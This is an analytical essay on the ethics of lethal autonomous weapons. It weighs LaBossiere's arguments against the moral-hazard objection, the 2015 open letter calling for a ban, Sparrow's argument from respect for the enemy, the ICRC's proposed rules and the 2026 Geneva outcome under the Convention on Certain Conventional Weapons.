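The threshold for war is how much a government must expect to gain, or fear to lose, before it chooses to fight. LaBossiere's swarm essay deals only with the cost in money. He suggests that the savings could pay for social programmes or, more likely, tax cuts for the wealthy. In the police robot essay he counts saving human lives as an advantage of expendable machines, but he does not ask in any of the posts found whether a government that risks fewer of its soldiers will fight more often.

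Others have asked this for years. David Kepes, writing about American drone strikes for the University of Toronto's Munk School, argues that drones are attractive because they save lives a government would otherwise have to risk. Governments are more willing to spend money than to risk lives, he says, and if they can go to war with less to lose, they will. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, apply the argument to autonomous weapons, which they think are already reducing the number of lives a government must risk in offensive war, and so the political risk of waging it. Economists use the term moral hazard for this sort of problem, in which people take more risks when somebody else bears the consequences.

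Machines can make a war more likely even while making it more expensive, which is why lives and money should be counted separately. In an invented example, a government thinks a disputed province is worth $10 billion. Conquering it with soldiers would cost $4 billion, and 2,000 of them would die. The government fears voters' anger over those deaths as much as losing another $8 billion, so the total is $12 billion and it doesn't invade. With machines, the war would cost $7 billion, but only 200 soldiers would die, which the government counts as $0.8 billion. The total is now $7.8 billion, so it invades.

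LaBossiere uses similar reasoning himself, about medicine. In a post on medical robots, he says that the fear of a horrible death deters some people from treating Ebola, and that more doctors would presumably volunteer if they could do it through a machine. If removing the danger makes people readier to treat the sick, it may also make them readier to fight. (He doesn't draw this conclusion about war.)

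The argument has an ugly side, since it relies on danger to soldiers to restrain politicians. The philosopher Bradley Strawser holds that commanders have a duty not to expose soldiers to unnecessary risk. Sháněl (2026) presses the moral-hazard worry in *The Moral Hazard of the AI Soldier*, but accepts that robots have a legitimate place in bomb disposal, logistics and protecting troops.

The evidence that governments behave this way is suggestive at best. According to Philosophy Talk's *The Ethics of Drone Warfare*, the United States carried out nine times as many drone attacks under Barack Obama as under George W. Bush, and American drone strikes killed at least 2,500 people in six years. These figures fit the argument, but drones also became better and more numerous in those years, some strikes probably replaced raids or bombing by piloted aircraft, and a strike is much smaller than a war.

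In the online discussion of *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety*, one writer doubts that such weapons would make war easier to start. The writer argues that governments go to war over national interest, that history doesn't suggest precise weapons make them much more willing to fight, and that any such effect is small compared with the direct reduction in harm. But the historical claim is about precision, and it doesn't address the moral-hazard argument, which is about fewer of a country's own soldiers dying. Even a government that thinks only of its interests will still weigh them against what it would lose by fighting.

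### Bogosian's reply

Kyle Bogosian makes a better objection in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He argues that a remotely operated vehicle protects soldiers just as well as an autonomous one. If governments banned autonomous weapons but still wanted to spare their troops, they would use remote-controlled weapons, and the threshold for war would fall anyway. The American figures partly support him, because those drones had human operators.

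His reply succeeds where remote control can replace autonomy, but often it can't. Each remote-controlled drone needs a trained person for as long as it is attacking, and a radio link that the enemy can jam. If a government could replace its infantry only with machines that work without operators, then autonomy itself lowers the threshold for war. How far it lowers it depends on how well jamming works and how scarce pilots are, and both vary from one war to the next.

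The comparison also weakens an argument for autonomous weapons. A remote operator is out of danger too, and has less reason to panic and shoot first. If remote control already provides much of the improvement in conduct that people expect from machines, the case for autonomy has to rest on its other advantages, such as speed, endurance and resistance to jamming, which have little to do with obeying the law.

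### Fewer wrongful deaths in more wars

Suppose that ten wars break out in a decade and each causes 1,000 wrongful deaths, for a total of 10,000. If autonomous weapons halved the deaths per war to 500, that would be a very good result by Arkin's standard. But if they also made wars twice as frequent, there would be twenty wars and still 10,000 wrongful deaths. If the weapons prevented only a quarter of the wrongful deaths in each war, just a one-third increase in the number of wars would cancel the gain.

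These numbers leave out soldiers killed lawfully and everyone who dies of hunger or disease, so doubling the number of wars could do much more harm than they show. They also hold only if the extra wars are as bad as the old ones. Wars that governments fight only because fighting has become easier may be smaller, and a few may be interventions that stop a massacre. Bogosian says there is no clear case that robotic weapons would increase total casualties, and he thinks opponents need one before they campaign against the weapons. He admits that he can't show the weapons would reduce casualties either.

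In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2026), Elke Schwarz proposes that people ask whether their present course is likely to lead to "a more violent future" instead of asking how to make weapons comply with the law. Wendell Wallach similarly complained in *Piecemeal Arguments Against Banning Killer Robots* (2015) that supporters thought it enough to describe situations in which a machine might act better than a soldier.

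*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* suggests that refusing to use AI that could reasonably reduce civilian harm may itself be a moral failure. This is persuasive for an officer in a war that has already begun, who can't change how many wars there are and should use whichever weapon will kill fewer civilians. But when a minister buys the weapons ten years earlier, the purchase may affect whether there is a war at all.

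## The case for a ban and LaBossiere's replies

Popular Science counted 437 words in the 2015 open letter, and its writer thought the letter read more like a Facebook post than a rallying cry. GBH's *researchers warn against autonomous weapons arms race* (2015) credits the idea to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. A copy on the website of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2015) gives 20,171 signatures, 2,981 of them from AI and robotics researchers. The total has since reached 34,378, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015).

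### What the signatories ask for

In the letter's last sentence, the signatories ask for a ban on weapons that are autonomous, offensive and "beyond meaningful human control". They give examples only for the first of these conditions. They count armed quadcopters that search for and kill people who meet preset criteria as autonomous, but not cruise missiles or remotely piloted drones, because humans make all the targeting decisions for those.

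The other two conditions are harder to apply. Suppose an army stations armed quadcopters along its own border and sets them to kill anyone who crosses at night. The army would call them defensive. An officer chose the area and the hours and can recall the machines, but it is unclear whether this amounts to meaningful control. Two people could disagree about whether the ban covers these quadcopters and still both sign the letter. The letter also contains nothing about enforcement, although an autonomous drone and a remote-controlled one can be the same aircraft with different software.

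The signatories mention that autonomous weapons might save soldiers' lives and make wars easier to start, but they think the key question is whether to start an arms race. They argue that if one major power pushes ahead with the weapons, others will follow. Because the weapons need no rare materials, they will become cheap and common, "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". The signatories expect them to then reach the black market, where terrorists, dictators and warlords can buy them to carry out assassinations, subdue populations and kill members of a particular ethnic group.

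### Would terrorists and warlords gain much?

In his February essay, LaBossiere disputes the end of this chain. He says such people would use autonomous weapons to do what they already do with existing weapons, and that they rarely have trouble finding humans willing to do evil. Killer robots are very competent in fiction, but nobody knows whether real ones, especially cheap ones, will be better at evil than humans.

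LaBossiere concedes that a small group that could never raise a human force might buy a cheap robot army, and he thinks these "Walmart" warlords could be a real threat. He points out that small groups can already do a lot of damage with homemade bombs, and that they could convert civilian drones or put machine guns on a self-driving car. But he allows that they would have a harder time without ready-made robotic weapons, so one could defend a ban on the utilitarian ground that it would mean fewer deaths and less oppression.

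He never answers this. The next paragraph of the essay is about the reputation of AI research.

The concession also fits badly with his later claim that AI weapons "would not seem to significantly increase" the capabilities of terrorists, warlords and dictators. The two remarks might be compatible if they concerned different people, since a dictator with a loyal army may gain little from robots while a dozen rich fanatics may gain a lot, but the later remark covers terrorists too, and many terrorist groups are small. The later remark is more defensible if it means only that autonomous weapons add little to anyone's power to destroy a city. But someone who wants to occupy a town or hunt down two hundred named people has little use for nerve gas and might find robots very useful.

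LaBossiere supports the later remark by saying that such people often have no problem using weapons of mass destruction already. They may have no moral objection to using them, but they are much less able to do so effectively. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect with trained chemists and plenty of money, released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995 and killed 14 people, which is far from mass destruction.

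His point about converted civilian machines is stronger. Owuamanam (2026) reports in *The machines must not choose who dies* that armed drones have spread from fewer than ten countries in 2010 to more than forty, and that over 65 non-state armed groups have some drone capability. Those figures cover drones in general, so they show that armed groups can get uncrewed aircraft without waiting for autonomous weapons. They also suggest that such groups quickly acquire what governments have. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, warns that people can build autonomous weapons cheaply and with few barriers. If the ICRC is right, the danger is greater than LaBossiere allows, but a ban would also do less to prevent it.

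A ban might still affect the software. A group that tapes a grenade to a hobby drone has no program for finding particular people or coordinating hundreds of aircraft. In the swarm essay, LaBossiere expects such software to be the expensive part and to spread by hacking, theft or sale. If armed forces never paid for it, there would be less to steal. But civilian image-recognition software keeps improving anyway, so a ban would probably only delay the spread of these capabilities, and nobody knows for how long.

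The best argument for a ban in the February essay is the utilitarian one, which LaBossiere makes himself and does not answer. He could have answered it by counting the lives that autonomous weapons might save. Suppose a ban prevented 2,000 killings a year by terrorists and warlords, but soldiers then killed 3,000 civilians a year whom machines would have spared. The ban would lead to 1,000 more deaths a year. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

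Tom Simpson, the philosopher who compared weapons with flood walls, replied to the letter in *Will killer robots be the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow?* He shares the signatories' fear and thinks the world would unquestionably be better if these weapons never existed, but he argues for regulation and arms control instead of a ban.

### The arms race itself

LaBossiere summarises the claim that an arms race would follow if one major power pushed ahead, but doesn't dispute it. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, explains why the pressure to make weapons autonomous is strong. Limited satellite bandwidth restricts how many remotely piloted aircraft a country can fly at once. Submarines have to keep radio silence, so nobody can steer an uncrewed one by radio in battle. Air combat may require decisions within seconds. Human operators also cost money and get bored.

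Sparrow suggests that a global treaty may be the only way to stop governments from building autonomous weapons, because a government that holds back alone gives its rivals an advantage. Even if all governments preferred a world without the weapons, each might still build them for fear of being the only one without any.

In 2015 the letter's signatories wanted to prevent an arms race in autonomous weapons. By June 2026 the ICRC was writing, in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), that the weapons were "already a reality" and that an arms race was speeding up their spread. The letter's prediction therefore looks accurate, but the ban it called for is now harder to apply because governments would have to give up weapons they already own.

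### The reputation of AI

The signatories' second argument is that most AI researchers have no interest in building weapons and don't want others to tarnish the field by doing so, because a public backlash could cost everyone the benefits of AI. (Some 3,000 researchers' signatures are impressive, but they don't establish what most researchers think.)

LaBossiere grants that the worry about a backlash against AI is reasonable. He says people do panic about useful technology, and cites the movement against vaccines and the alarm over genetically modified crops. But nobody had turned vaccines or crops into weapons, so he concludes that a backlash against AI could start anywhere, for instance with self-driving cars, and for no good reason. He adds that military use rarely puts the public off a technology. People fly in planes although air forces kill with them, and most people love GPS, which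 the military developed.

The vaccine and crop examples show that a backlash can happen without a weapon, but weapons could still make one more likely. Planes and GPS are better evidence for him, but he picked two technologies that were plainly useful to civilians. Nuclear physics had a different history. Hospitals dropped "nuclear" from the name of magnetic resonance imaging largely because the word frightened patients, even though the scan has nothing to do with bombs or radioactivity. An autonomous drone that massacred a wedding party might make people similarly afraid of the word "AI".

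Even so, protecting the reputation of a research field is a weak reason for a ban. It would be strange to give up autonomous weapons for that reason if they spared many civilians, and if they killed many more civilians, those deaths would be a far better reason for governments to ban them.

### The comparison with weapons of mass destruction

The signatories also point out that chemists and biologists supported the bans on chemical and biological weapons, and that physicists supported treaties against space-based nuclear weapons and blinding lasers. LaBossiere thinks this might be meant either to show AI researchers that scientists commonly support bans in their own fields or to compare autonomous weapons with weapons of mass destruction.

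He replies only to the second reading. Nerve gas and nuclear bombs harm everyone within reach, he says, while most proposed autonomous weapons are supposed to be precise. An autonomous weapon could carry nerve gas or be ordered to kill everybody, but autonomy doesn't require either.

The first reading fits the sentence about chemists and biologists better, because that sentence comes in the paragraph on AI's reputation. But the second has some support elsewhere in the letter. The signatories note that people have described autonomous weapons as the third revolution in warfare, after gunpowder and nuclear arms, although they also point out that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear arms, need no costly materials. Others explicitly compared autonomous weapons to nuclear arms. Asaro, in *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*, responded to the letter in the week of the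 seventieth anniversary of the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which together killed over 200,000 people.

LaBossiere leaves out blinding lasers, the banned weapon most awkward for his argument. A soldier can aim such a laser at one enemy's eyes and harm nobody else, yet governments banned these weapons in 1995, before their use had spread. So a weapon doesn't have to be indiscriminate to deserve a ban, and showing that autonomous weapons could be precise doesn't settle whether governments should allow them.

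His own example of the land mine is a bigger problem for his argument. It shows how governments have dealt with an indiscriminate autonomous weapon, although one example can't refute his claim that autonomous weapons need not be indiscriminate. The 1997 mine treaty covers mines designed to be "exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". It has no exception for smarter mines that switch themselves off after a month. It permits a Claymore, a case of explosive and steel balls, if a soldier watches the path and sets it off by hand, but not if the soldier attaches a tripwire and leaves. The treaty's distinction therefore depends on whether a person decides when the weapon goes off, which is very close to the distinction between remote-controlled and autonomous weapons.

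LaBossiere could reply that a person matters there only because a tripwire can't tell a child from a soldier, and that a machine able to tell them apart would deserve different treatment. That reply is fair if someone builds such a machine and shows that it works.

Another objection is that even precise weapons can kill on an enormous scale if there are enough of them. At an invented price of $500 each, 100,000 drones would cost $50 million, about as much as four of the fighter jets in LaBossiere's swarm essay. If each drone killed one person, they would kill about half as many people as the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Remote control limits the scale because it requires operators. If one operator can carry out ten attacks a day, 100,000 attacks in a day take 10,000 operators, and somebody has to recruit and train them and trust them to keep quiet. Autonomous drones remove most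 of that difficulty. An attacker would need more than 100,000 drones, because many would fail or miss and jamming or nets would stop others, but would still not need the operators.

The word "discriminating" is also ambiguous. Under the laws of war, a discriminating weapon spares civilians, but in an engineer's sense it hits whatever matches its criteria, which might be a list of journalists or the features of an ethnic group. A government that wants to murder a minority without destroying the city can't use a nuclear bomb, but it might be able to use drones that discriminate extremely well in the engineer's sense. LaBossiere mentions ethnic cleansing when he summarises the proliferation argument, but he treats precision only as an advantage.

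### Respect for the enemy

None of the letter's arguments would apply to a careful army that used autonomous weapons only against enemy soldiers and never let the technology leak, but some people object even to that use. Ian Kerr, a Canadian law professor who signed the letter, argued in *A Ban On Killer Robots Is The Ethical Choice* (2015) that there were ethical grounds for a ban in addition to concerns about an arms race. The responsibility gap, if it exists, would be one such ground.

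Sparrow's *Robots and respect* contains a more developed objection. He thinks autonomous weapons are unlikely to be ethical against insurgents or infantry in cities for the foreseeable future. He concedes that using them in some restricted settings, against particular sorts of targets, could pass the usual tests, but argues that something would still be wrong with it.

Sparrow starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that hostility must be directed at people because of something about them, such as the danger they pose. This explains why a soldier may shoot an enemy gunner but not the gunner's family, even if killing the family would end the war sooner. Sparrow infers that soldiers owe their enemies a kind of respect even while trying to kill them, and that killing them with an autonomous weapon fails to show it. Suppose a sniper shoots one soldier after watching him carry shells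 to a gun, and a drone kills another because his outline matched a pattern, without anyone on the other side knowing he was there. Both were lawful targets, but on this view the second soldier suffered an extra wrong.

Sparrow himself identifies a weak point in the argument. Its strongest form requires that the drone did the killing. If an officer killed the man with the drone, then a human being did regard him as an enemy, much as when a gunner shells a wood. The objection then depends on what killing people in this way expresses, which is partly a matter of convention. Customs for treating the dead vary between countries too, yet an army that knowingly breaks them insults the people it is fighting. Sparrow thinks this is enough to support a prohibition, though he admits that it is a weaker basis than critics have sometimes claimed. Conventions can also change, so the objection might weaken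 if soldiers on all sides got used to the machines.

Bogosian replies that infantry often don't pick out individual enemies. They fire machine guns at a position to keep everyone's head down, or throw grenades, following a drill without deliberating over each death. This seriously weakens the idea that somebody must weigh every killing as it happens. Owuamanam, a Jesuit who has done humanitarian work in Nigeria, requires roughly that when he objects that no one "holds that death in conscience". By that standard most artillery fire would be wrong. Bogosian's reply does less damage to Sparrow's version. A machine-gunner fires at a hedge because he thinks enemies are behind it, while an officer who sends drones to search a valley for a day may think only that some enemies will probably turn up. But an artillery crew shelling a road at night is in much the same position as that officer, so the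 difference is one of degree.

LaBossiere doesn't address the argument from respect in the February essay or in any other post found for this report. His comparison of a military robot with a supermarket door suggests that he would call the drone a means and reject the strongest form of the argument. Yet in the Dallas essay he insists that even the worst criminal is a human being, and that this counts against sending a machine to kill him. He was arguing there that the police should try to capture the man. It is unclear whether he thinks an enemy soldier has grounds to complain about how a machine selects him.

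Owuamanam also raises an objection about inequality. Only a few countries can build the most advanced weapons, and he expects them to be used against people in poor countries, as Maxim guns were used against fighters with spears and shields in the 1893 war in what is now Zimbabwe. This seems to conflict with the letter's prediction that everyone will have the weapons. He reconciles the two by expecting powerful countries to have them first and everyone else to get them later. LaBossiere doesn't discuss this objection either.

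### The ICRC's proposal

The ICRC says it does not aim to ban all autonomous weapons. It proposes that governments prohibit those whose effects users can't sufficiently understand or predict, along with those that target people directly, and restrict the rest. The restrictions include limits on the kind of target and on the duration, area and scale of the weapon's operation (ICRC, 2026). Users would also have to keep the weapon away from civilians, supervise it and be able to switch it off.

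For example, a drone that targets infantry would be illegal however accurate it was, while one that attacks tanks in an empty desert for an hour could be legal. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) explains that machines should attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. A civilian bus is a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may be carrying schoolchildren by the time the weapon arrives.

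The ICRC's proposal is a better target for LaBossiere's replies than the letter because it is more precise. He could accept the ban on unpredictable weapons without giving up anything he says about precision. If he objects, it would have to be to the ban on targeting people. The ICRC defends that ban mostly on practical grounds. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk to civilians or to soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, and it worries about police forces, criminals and terrorists getting hold of them. Mines, LaBossiere's one real example of an autonomous weapon, are in effect the model for the ban. The draft clause covers weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", which is nearly the wording of the mine treaty.

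The ICRC also says that the most technologically sophisticated recent wars have brought widespread devastation and no better outcomes for civilians. That is a good reason to distrust promises about precision, but it isn't direct evidence about autonomous weapons, which caused only a small share of the deaths in those wars.

### The Geneva decision

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which they also used to ban blinding lasers. The treaty has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. An expert group adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. The draft that the ICRC commented on in August already lacked any ban on targeting people.

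On 21 November 2026 the convention's review conference in Geneva agreed to develop rules within two years. Reuters (2026) reported that about 100 countries had wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed opening negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

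Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that the wording got weaker overnight. At about two in the morning, the text on screen would have had governments "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Løvold writes for the newsletter of Lex International, an advocacy group that was disappointed by the result. Whether the instrument will be legally binding remains undecided.

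The 2023 mandate was to "consider and formulate" a set of elements of an instrument (quoted in United Nations, 2025), but now governments are supposed to produce the instrument itself. The UN's disarmament chief called this a significant achievement, while conceding that people could see the glass as half empty. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

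Supporters of a treaty could go elsewhere. The UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, backed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6 in December 2025. Governments negotiated the mine treaty outside the convention after talks within it disappointed them. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the mine treaty, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would leave because of the threat from Russia.

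A treaty like that could still make autonomous weapons disreputable and stop many governments from buying them. It would do much less about LaBossiere's "Walmart" warlords, who could buy or steal them from countries that didn't sign.
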